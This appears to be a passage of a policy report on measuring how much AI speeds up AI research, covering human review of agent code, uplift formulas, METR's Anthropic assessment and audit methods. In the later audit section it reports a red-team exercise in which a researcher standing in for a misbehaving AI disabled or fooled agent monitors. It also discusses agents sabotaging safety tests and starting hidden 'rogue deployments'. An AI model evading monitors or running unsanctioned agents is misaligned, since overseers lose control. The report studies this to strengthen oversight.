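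In March 2026, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), titled *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* The law firm Wiggin explains that, under the guidance, a decision is solely automated if no human is *meaningfully* involved. According to an article published by the legal directory Chambers, the involvement must be active and genuine, and the person must have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect.

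These conditions would work for AI research too. An approval would not count if it came after the training run had started, or from a junior employee with no power to stop the run. The requirement of genuine involvement would exclude approvals clicked through in five seconds, although someone would still have to prove that the reviewer hadn't looked at what they were approving.

It has also been hard to prove in data protection that human review is real. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the ICO studied more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight. The regulator's draft impact assessment (ICO, 2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A rejected applicant can complain, but if an engineer at an AI company approved a change without reading it, probably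 nobody outside the company would know.

In February 2026 Britain loosened the rule, replacing Article 22 with provisions that generally allow automated decisions as long as organisations adopt safeguards (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The definition still matters because it determines which decisions need those safeguards.

### Testing whether review is real

A company can easily log how long a reviewer spends on each change, but it has to measure active reading rather than waiting. In the study of 400 reviewers, comments became rarer while the median time from a change's submission to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, perhaps because changes sat longer in a queue. The time-tracking software that Chan and colleagues propose could recognise from a researcher's screen when they are reviewing AI output, but a reviewer could defeat it by leaving a change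 open and scrolling occasionally.

The rate at which reviewers reject or change the work is harder to interpret, because they should approve nearly everything if the work is nearly always good. OpenAI found that people intervened in most of its agents' longer successful tasks. This suggests real supervision, though helping an agent during a task is different from checking its result. Reviewers could also raise the rate by asking for trivial changes, such as renaming a variable. Counting only changes that affect what the code does would prevent this, but agents could still submit work with obvious flaws for people to fix.

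The wording of review comments is a poor test of whether human review is only nominal. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, studied the same 400 reviewers and found that their comments remained as varied, specific and actionable as before while approvals rose. Reviewers could also have an AI write their comments.

An outside auditor could pick a few recent changes at random and ask each reviewer what the change does, why the agent chose that approach and what might break. Someone who had only clicked "approve" would struggle to answer. One Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". An approval log would not record that loss of understanding. Reviewers could prepare by reading an AI's summary, so the auditor should give no notice and ask about details a summary would leave out. Even a good explanation doesn't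 show that the reviewer would have spotted a mistake.

An outside body can test human review directly by planting known mistakes in agents' changes, counting how many the reviewers catch, and blocking the rest before they do harm. It should also record what the automated reviewer catches alone. Suppose it plants 100 errors, the automated reviewer finds 70, and people find three of the other 30. The company could truthfully advertise a detection rate of 73%, but its human reviewers contributed only three percentage points. The sabotage tests that Chan and colleagues propose measure a company's safeguards as a whole, so they would need this separate count to show what people add.

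With only 30 errors left for people to find, a catch rate of 10% has a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 27%. This range is narrow enough to show that review is very weak, but too wide to rank companies. A company could improve its score by planting easy errors, warning staff in advance or testing its most careful team, so outsiders should choose the errors, the dates and the reviewers.

Real mistakes provide a further check on human review. The defect records that Chan and colleagues propose would also show when each defect was found. If reviewers find few defects and many more are found after release, the review is probably nominal. A company could hide this by searching less thoroughly for defects after release.

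### When light review is reasonable

Reading every line of code can be a waste of time. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo's team can review most of its routine clean-up changes in less than a minute. Its engineers focus on automatic rules and tests that apply to every change, and on checking that the product does what users need.

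The argument is sound when mistakes are easy to fix. Suppose a careful review takes 40 minutes and finds one serious fault in every 100 changes, so finding each fault takes about 67 hours. The company should skip the review if the fault would take five hours to fix after release, but the review is well worth the time if the fault would ruin a $10 million training run.

Mistakes also have to be visible. Hundreds of OpenAI employees used the product Lopopolo's team built and would have noticed if a feature stopped working. But a bug that makes a safety test too easy might not cause crashes or complaints, and an agent trying to sabotage research would avoid causing either. Lopopolo also cautions that other projects should not expect the same results without a similar investment in tools and structure.

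When light review is justified, the company can defend it openly without calling the work closely supervised. It could report what share of agents' changes people read in full, read in part, approved without reading, or never saw, and how many planted errors the reviewers caught. A company with excellent agents might report that people read only 5% of the changes and explain why that was enough.

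## From activity to progress: bottlenecks and counterfactual estimates

A company can know exactly how much code its agents write, and how closely people read it, without knowing how much faster its models are improving because of AI. It can estimate this in two ways. One is to start from the researchers' work and calculate how much speeding up one part speeds up the whole. The other is to measure progress itself and estimate how much slower it would have been without AI. Both give counterfactual measures, which compare what the company achieved with what it would have achieved without AI.

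### Amdahl's law

Take a job that lasts one unit of time. AI makes a fraction p of it s times as fast and leaves the rest alone. The first part now takes p/s, the rest still takes 1 − p, and the speed-up S is the old time divided by the new:

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the ten-person team, coding took half the hours and became five times as fast, so S = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1) = 1.67. Doubling the speed of coding again would raise S only to 1.82. Doubling the speed of the other work instead would raise it to 2.86, because that work now takes 200 of the team's 240 hours.

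The formula also puts numbers on a problem that Chan and colleagues described, in which a company automates nearly everything and one human activity still holds it back. Suppose AI does its part of the work 100 times as fast as people did:

| Share of the original work that AI does | Speed-up | AI's share of the time the job now takes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 17 times | 16% |
| 99% | 50 times | 50% |

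Between the two rows, research becomes three times as fast, but the ordinary share of tasks done by AI rises by only four percentage points. The share in the last column, which weights each task by the time it currently takes, rises from 16% to 50%. This weighting understates how much of the work AI does, but it shows when AI starts to take over the steps that limit the pace of research, which a regulator worried about sudden acceleration would want to know.

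Adding up hours is only a rough way to find bottlenecks, because research tasks overlap. If a training run takes a week, an agent that writes the documentation in a minute instead of a day doesn't shorten the project, because everyone is still waiting for the run, but an agent that fixes a crash in the run an hour sooner shortens the project by an hour. To calculate a bottleneck-weighted share properly, a company would need records of which tasks were waiting for which others, and few companies are likely to have them.

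### When people change what they do

Amdahl's law assumes that the team does the same mix of work as before, but teams change the mix when AI makes code easier to produce. A researcher who once spent two days working out which of four versions of sparse attention was worth testing can now have agents build all four. To that extent, code and careful thought are substitutes, because more of one can make up for less of the other. They are complements to the extent that each is of little use without the other, as when extra code doesn't help much because nobody has time to read the results.

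Economists express how easily one input can replace another as a single number, the elasticity of substitution (σ). At zero, no replacement is possible, and higher values mean that it is easier. Kwa, the METR researcher who analysed Anthropic's code output, uses a standard formula that includes it:

U = (β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

U is the uplift, β is the share of time spent on coding before AI, and g is how many times faster AI makes coding. The formula assumes that AI speeds up only coding and that people divide their time in the most productive way. It becomes Amdahl's law when σ is 0 and approaches U = g^β as σ approaches 1. The second result comes from the Cobb-Douglas production function, a common rule for calculating output from two inputs.

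For the ten-person team, with β at 0.5 and g at 5, the choice of σ makes a large difference:

| σ | Uplift |
|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.91 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.24 |
| 2 | 3.00 |

A company that knew its coding had become exactly five times as fast could therefore defend any figure from 1.67 to 3.

### Kwa's estimate for Anthropic

Kwa avoids most of this problem by starting from how much code people produce instead of how fast they write it. Anthropic puts this at eight times the old level per person. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, which was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and that the amount of other work they do has stayed the same. The Cobb-Douglas rule then gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

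Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains a demanding sense of uplift. An uplift of four means that a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but technical staff who got four hours of work done in every hour, in meetings as well as in coding. Having four times as many staff would usually be worth less, because people have to coordinate.

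Kwa then tried other values of σ. For each one, he worked out how much faster coding must have become, and how much time people must now spend on it, to produce eight times as much code:

| σ | Coding speed-up | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

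The uplift barely changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people spend less of their time coding, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding extremely fast. That speed-up frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, people spend nearly all day on it, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. Kwa considers the first row implausible because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time coding.

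The uplift estimate is stable partly by luck, because σ has almost no effect when output rises by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to Anthropic's figure of eight. At a 4.4-fold increase, the uplift would still vary little, from 1.97 at σ = 2 to 2.22 at σ = 0.5.

The share of time researchers spent coding before AI matters far more. The Cobb-Douglas uplift is 2.3 if that share was 40%, 3.5 if it was 60%, and below two if it was less than a third. Kwa kept the share at 50% and says a more thorough analysis should vary it. The researchers Owen interviewed gave such different accounts of their time that both 40% and 60% seem possible.

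Kwa also allowed for the likelihood that AI helps less with the code that matters most. In one version of this model, low-stakes code originally took half of all coding time. AI speeds up low-stakes code by a factor of 22.6 but high-stakes code by only 2.8, and the uplift is 2.49. As the share of low-stakes code varies from 30% to 90%, the uplift ranges from 2.33 to 2.66.

Adjusting for the wordiness of AI-written code lowers all these figures. Kwa roughly estimates that AI uses 1.83 times as many lines. Dividing eight by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, and the square root of that is about 2.1. The model with two kinds of code gives 1.84 to 2.08. Across the full confidence interval for wordiness, the simple version gives about 1.8 to 2.6.

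### What could be wrong with it

The calculation assumes that people divide their time in the way that is best for research. If σ were zero, it would make no sense for them to write eight times as much code, because the other half of the work would hold them back after the first doubling. Kwa concludes that code must be able to replace some of the other work. But a sceptic could accept the strict bottleneck and conclude that much of the new code is a waste of time. Anthropic's count also includes code for products such as Claude Code, and a better product can bring in money without making the next model smarter.

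In a footnote, Kwa quotes a colleague, Nate Rush, who agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold and Kwa's argument fails. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of 1.6. The objection is strong because neither correction is extreme and their effects multiply.

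Other errors would make the estimate too low. Kwa assumes that AI doesn't speed up the half of the job that isn't coding. If AI makes that half even 1.3 times as fast, the uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Overall, Kwa thinks the uplift from coding agents is probably above two, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. A range of 1.6 to 3.2 is easier to defend. Anthropic could narrow it considerably by publishing how its researchers divided their time before and after they had agents.

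### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even a researcher who works 2.83 times as fast still has to wait for chips. To convert uplift into overall progress, Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the speed-up of research is:

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With unchanged computing power, an uplift of 2.83 multiplies the pace of progress by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. The uplift corrected for wordiness, 2.1, multiplies it by 1.5. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. This helps to explain why Anthropic could report in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling its overall pace of progress, while Kwa put the uplift of its researchers at more than two.

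Kwa doesn't find the lower number reassuring. Compute is tripling every year, which by the same formula multiplies research input by about 1.6 annually even without AI. If compute grew eightfold in two years and uplift reached 3.5, progress would be about five times as fast, but AI's own contribution would have only just reached a factor of two.

Others convert the figures differently. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd took Greenblatt's estimate that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.6 times as productive in spring 2026, and estimated that this made progress 1.2 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula would give 1.3.

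*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works in the opposite direction and gets a much larger figure for labour. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its study of Anthropic, treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of the methods. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of growth in capability if they account for half of that growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they account for two-thirds. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the factor for methods. Allowing for uncertainty about how much AI has contributed, Cotra estimates that it has sped up labour by a factor of roughly four to nine.

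Cotra thinks the figure may now be about ten, because faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But people have often overestimated how much AI helps them, so the match is only weak support for the estimate.

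Suppose a company discloses that AI makes its researchers four times as fast. Progress is then 2.1 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, but 1.5 times as fast by Cotra's reasoning, with methods responsible for half the growth. The company would exceed a limit set at a doubling of progress only under Greenblatt's formula, even if everyone agreed on how much faster its researchers were.

### Measuring progress directly at Anthropic

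METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic avoids this conversion by looking at the models themselves. The public part of the evidence centres on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Todd, Epoch AI's index combines 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. Anthropic probably uses a larger set that includes internal tests and more coding and agent tasks.

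An average of test scores would be misleading, because it rises more slowly as models approach 100% on the easier tests. The index instead estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test. In the simplest version of this method, a model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty matches its ability, 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher. The two steps count as equal progress, although the first adds 23 points to the score and the second only 15. Harder tests can replace those that become too easy, while ability is still measured on the same scale.

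Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, Anthropic therefore made almost as much progress as it would have made in two years at the earlier rate.

The interval covers only statistical error under one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. After also considering other evidence, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast, though it would not be surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view.

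One such choice is how to treat the time between releases. Epoch AI prepares its data in four ways when it looks for acceleration, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. Suppose a company's best internal model improves steadily by 12 points a year. Its best public model is on average three points behind if the company releases a model every six months, and half a point behind if it releases one every month. Switching to monthly releases therefore adds 2.5 points to the public record in a year, which looks like a 20% acceleration although the research is no faster.

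The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Anthropic's unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. He adds that the public models alone fit a different explanation, in which Mythos was a single jump and the pace was the same before and after it. The difference matters a lot for forecasts, because a single jump would not make later progress faster.

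In May, Todd had thought a one-off jump was quite likely. Mythos might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up on an index where it had lagged. It might also have trained Mythos with an unusually large increase in compute, which it could not keep repeating. Todd suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above the trend. The internal models that METR saw were above it, which counts against a one-off jump.

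The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's scores from before October 2025 may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, which would make 1.9 a better guide to real ability than 1.4. Since we don't know which is right, 1.9 is better treated as the upper part of a plausible range than as its middle.

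### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Compute and headcount were already growing before October 2025, and that growth contributed to the earlier pace of progress, so they can explain the acceleration only if they began to grow faster. METR had internal data on both, and Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Cotra assumes that the human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but its reasons are not public because Anthropic redacted them.

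METR does not apply the 80% to the whole period. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause.

The 80% is easy to misread because it applies only to the increase in pace. If the pace rose to 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the 0.9 increase, other factors alone would have raised the pace to 1.18, and AI multiplied that by 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6. The same calculation with the 1.4 estimate for all developers gives about 1.3. AI's contribution is therefore smaller than the headline figure, which is all that news reports tend to give. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) also changed the baseline, reporting that Anthropic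 was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That comparison starts from November 2025, after the faster pace had begun.

The 1.6 falls between Kwa's 1.5 and 1.77 for overall progress, which is mildly encouraging because Kwa started from lines of code and METR from test scores. But Kwa's baseline is the years before 2025, and he counted only AI's help with coding, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

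METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Researchers whose results contradict their expectations are less likely to have read their own views into the data. The index's narrow coverage is a more serious weakness. Benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers, which AI can practise almost without limit, and progress on open-ended work may be slower. Two weeks later, METR warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Anthropic has the same difficulty, and Benzinga (2026) reports that the company lowered its confidence in its August estimate because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements.

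### No significant speed-up at Google DeepMind

By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on its new model, found in October "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, although AI was automating some parts of the research with people still involved.

Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code. That share covers the whole company, not just its AI lab, but it suggests that heavy use of AI for coding does not necessarily make research much faster.

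The contrast with Anthropic may be real. Google DeepMind may use agents less, or be held back more by steps that agents can't speed up. High shares of AI-written code at both companies would then have had quite different effects, which is consistent with Amdahl's law. The difference could also come from the measurements, because the companies have no common measure of progress. Anthropic has AECI, and in November OpenAI reported on its own index, the OpenAI ECI.

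Even a steady pace wouldn't show that AI made no difference. Suppose the remaining ideas are harder to find, so that the pace of progress would have fallen by 20% without AI. If AI kept it at its old level, research is 1.25 times as fast as it would be without AI, but a comparison with last year shows no acceleration. For the same reason, the 1.6 calculated for Anthropic could be too low.

Six weeks after the Argon report, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, made a more dramatic claim. He told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in recent quality gains and the faster release schedule, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

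These statements can both be true. Kavukcuoglu used "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps researchers design, tune and debug its successors, and he did not say that it did so alone. AI could be a major factor in the gains while the overall rate of progress stayed on its old trend. More frequent releases are also weak evidence of faster research. Something may also have changed between October and late November, or an interview about successful products may encourage bolder language than a safety report. Google DeepMind could help settle the matter by publishing comparable capability scores for its older models and for all four Gemini 4 models.

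### Counterfactual estimates as disclosures

If disclosure is meant to show whether AI is speeding up its own development, the most relevant figure is an estimate of AI's effect on progress. It is also the figure a company can least directly observe. Anthropic, for example, can count lines of code and agent-hours from its records, but it can't observe how fast it would have progressed without AI. Someone has to estimate that, and reasonable people will reach different estimates.

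The choice of baseline alone can decide whether a company has crossed a threshold. According to Todd, Epoch AI believes that progress had already sped up in early 2024. Suppose an index rose by 10 points a year before 2024, 20 points a year from then until October 2025, and 38 points a year since. The current pace would be 1.9 times the 2024–2025 rate, just short of a doubling, but 3.8 times the pre-2024 rate. Chan and colleagues described Anthropic's threshold as a doubling of the 2018–2024 rate. As Cotra summarises it, the version in force since July 2026 refers to the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, which leaves room for disagreement about when that period ended.

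That version also requires that the acceleration be plausibly attributable to AI. If most of a doubling must come from AI, Anthropic is at or near the threshold, and Cotra believes the company has crossed it. If AI's contribution alone must reach a factor of two, the factor of 1.6 calculated from METR's figures is clearly too low. Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

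A company can describe such an estimate accurately and still leave the wrong impression. The public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But in the private version Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the company's data that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

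A company that wants a low figure could start its baseline late, after AI had begun to help, or leave out unreleased models. It could also attribute as much progress as possible to compute, which is hard to dispute when a better model and a bigger training run arrive together. A company that wants to impress investors could start the baseline early, add tests that its latest models do well on, and report the total acceleration as if AI had caused all of it.

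Writing one formula into law would prevent some of this, but it would also lock in an exponent or a time share that nobody has measured well. It would be better to require companies to report the inputs to the calculation: the index score and completion date of every large model, including unreleased ones, the tests behind the index, and the growth in research staff and in compute for training and experiments. Companies could report the most sensitive inputs confidentially. Each company would then give its own estimate with the baseline and model it used, and anyone with access to the inputs could redo the calculation with a different baseline or model. A company that changed its tests would have to recalculate its earlier scores.

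## Checking reported figures with logs and outside auditors

Recalculating a company's estimate is useful only if the inputs are right, and outsiders have mostly had to trust that they are. When Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code, Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited the company's figures, which came out days after it filed to go public. But companies already have records that an auditor could use to check many such figures.

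### Records that companies already keep

| Record | What it can help to confirm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship labels on code | AI's share of code | Code that staff paste from a chat window, and later edits by people |
| Agents' session logs | Agent-hours, success rates, how often people step in | Agents that run on tools the company doesn't log |
| Token accounts | How much text agents produce and what it costs | Whether the text was any use |
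| Cluster schedules | How a company divides its computing power | The real purpose of a job, if its label is wrong |
| Approval records | Who approved a change, and when | How closely that person read it |

Auditors can recount the survey answers and redo the calculations, but they can't use these records to confirm that staff are right about their own productivity or to determine how fast a company would have progressed without AI.

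Authorship labels need the most improvement. Some coding agents add a line to each change that names them as a co-author, but the line covers the whole change, so it can't separate an agent's 300 lines from a person's 30. Anyone can also delete it. A better standard would label each line of code as AI, human, mixed or unknown, and record the model and the session that produced it. An auditor could then open the session log and see how the agent came to write those lines. The "unknown" label would stop companies from counting untraceable code as human. If 60% of lines are labeled AI, 25% human and 15% unknown, AI's share is between 60% and 75%, and the company should report that range.

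### Matching agent-hours to tokens and bills

Suppose a company with 200 researchers reports 100,000 agent-hours for a month, or about 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An auditor picks 400 of those hours at random and finds from the session logs that agents wrote an average of 90,000 tokens an hour. The model can write twice as fast, but the agents spent half their time waiting for tests and other software. If the reported hours are right, the agents should have written about 9 billion tokens. The company's token account shows 8.3 billion, or 8% less.

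That gap could easily be due to chance. If the standard deviation of hourly output is also 90,000 tokens, the average of 400 hours has a standard error of 90,000 ÷ √400 = 4,500 tokens, or 5% of the mean. The 95% margin of error is therefore about 10% either way, and the company should have to explain any gap larger than that.

| Tokens in the account | Compared with 9 billion | What the auditor should look for |
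|---|---|---|
| 8.3 billion | 8% less | Nothing, since chance could explain it |
| 4.5 billion | 50% less | Hours that the company counted twice, or tokens charged to another account |
| 13.5 billion | 50% more | Agents that the company left out of its hours |

Leaving idle agents open would not create a gap, because the sample would also include idle hours, which would lower the expected number of tokens. The auditor would notice the unusually low output per hour.

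The bill is a stricter check because it involves no sampling. At $20 per million tokens, 8.3 billion tokens cost $166,000. If the company paid $170,000, the difference of about 2% could come from work done on the last night of the previous month. A gap of more than 5% would need a better explanation. A frontier developer that runs its own models may have no outside bill, but it can use the cluster schedule. If each chip generates 1,000 tokens a second across all the agents it serves, 8.3 billion tokens take about 2,300 chip-hours, and the schedule should show at least that much time set aside for internal use.

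The auditor should also pick charges from the bill at random and look for the sessions behind them, because a sample of reported hours cannot include an agent that the company failed to report.

### Making logs hard to alter

These checks fail if someone can edit the logs. METR's *Progress Report* describes an exercise in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting in place of a misbehaving AI model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's agents. METR thinks current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research also found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live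 systems, but METR has not verified this.

A company can make its logs tamper-evident by linking the entries together. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the text of each entry and the hash of the entry before it, so changing one word in an entry changes its hash and every later one. If the company sends the latest hash to an outside body every evening, auditors will find a mismatch at the next audit if an older entry has been altered or deleted. The company can send the hash without disclosing what the log contains.

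This protects entries only after the software has made them. It doesn't help if an agent runs on a machine that keeps no log, or if someone records a false purpose for a job. An auditor would still need the bills and cluster schedules.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest outside check so far is METR's assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

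According to METR's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic shared metrics on pre-training and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of the speed-up from AI, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica reports that METR also saw staffing data and employee surveys.

METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Brinsa considers the date when each model became available to most employees one of the most useful items, because it puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. The interviews added explanations that no log contains, though these explanations differed. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. Another thought hiring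 was probably the biggest reason for the acceleration.

Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety research. METR therefore could not verify Anthropic's statement that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July, so that figure is still based on the company's own records.

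Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information, and used that right to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published a table of what it could not describe, which covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to METR, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have read it differently, so withholding it is a greater loss than withholding an undisputed number would be.

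METR's independence was good but imperfect. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Evaluators who need a company's permission to do their work depend on that company even if they take no money from it.

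### What the August Risk Report left out

An auditor who checked only whether each statement was true would have found little wrong with the public account of research speed in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", which matched its private central estimate of just under two. But according to Brinsa, the private version allowed for a higher figure, and one indicator in it implied 1.97.

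The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" would also be true of a speed-up of 1.1. The difference between 1.1 and 1.97 matters because Anthropic's safety threshold is based on a doubling of the pace of progress, so readers most needed to know how close the company was to that threshold. In Anthropic's defence, it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public version omitted reassuring information as well as alarming information.

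Readers couldn't correct for omissions they didn't know about. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the August report moderately good news overall, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". METR's account of the private version came out on 5 November, about twelve weeks after the report. An evaluator with access to private evidence doesn't necessarily check what the company left out. Anthropic's February report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR did not review whether excluding that evidence was appropriate.

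Auditors could test whether a public summary is misleading by giving it to ten specialists who have not seen the private version and asking each to estimate the speed-up. If their average answer is 1.4 and the company's private estimate is 1.9, the summary is misleading even if every sentence in it is true. A simpler rule would require a company that reports a figure as below a threshold to publish its central estimate and range as well.

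### Evaluators inside the company

METR's terms for working with Anthropic have changed quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR staff would also work inside the company as embedded evaluators, with access much like an employee's.

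| METR's work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could block |
|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment risks (October 2026) | The internal Risk Report | The whole review, or any part of it |
| Assessment of acceleration (November 2026) | Internal data and interviews | Any non-public information |
| Embedded evaluation (announced October 2026) | Internal tools and staff, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams do | Information in narrow categories set in advance |

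Anthropic had the power to block the entire misalignment review but redacted nothing from it, whereas it removed a great deal from the acceleration assessment. This is probably because the misalignment review was lightweight, covered one document and contained few secrets. The right to publish therefore matters most to evaluators who have seen the most confidential information.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace at Anthropic. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic has given up its veto, but can still require redactions in categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about the architecture of its models. METR may say publicly whether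 it thinks a redaction was justified. If Anthropic reads these categories broadly, for example by counting estimates of algorithmic progress as information about architecture, the next assessment could lose much of the same evidence as the last one.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in the largest banks. But those examiners have legal powers and the banks can't send them away, whereas Anthropic invited METR.

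Besides METR, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions the White House accord, whose signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. That could pay for far more auditing than a small nonprofit can do, but a firm that has invested so much has a reason to keep the company it evaluates happy. Anthropic acknowledges there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them.

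### Assessing several companies at once

Evaluators who work inside one company can't tell whether its figures mean the same as a competitor's. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that companies will accept a joint assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered one month. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models and reviewed non-public information, including how the companies used the models internally.

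METR studied whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's explanation of the terms, under which each company received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. Unless the report noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing else that was important to its conclusions.

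A similar exercise could measure research automation at all four companies with one set of definitions. It could show, for example, how OpenAI's 3.1 agent-hours per human hour compare with Anthropic's six once both companies treat waiting time and autonomous agents the same way. METR thinks assessing a company periodically is much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing each model at its public release. The same should hold for research automation, because a company can use a model in its research long before releasing it.

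### A workable audit

An auditor and a company would need to agree on definitions and scope before anyone collected data. If the company later removed part of the scope, as Anthropic did with the compute check, the auditor should report the change and any reason the company gave.

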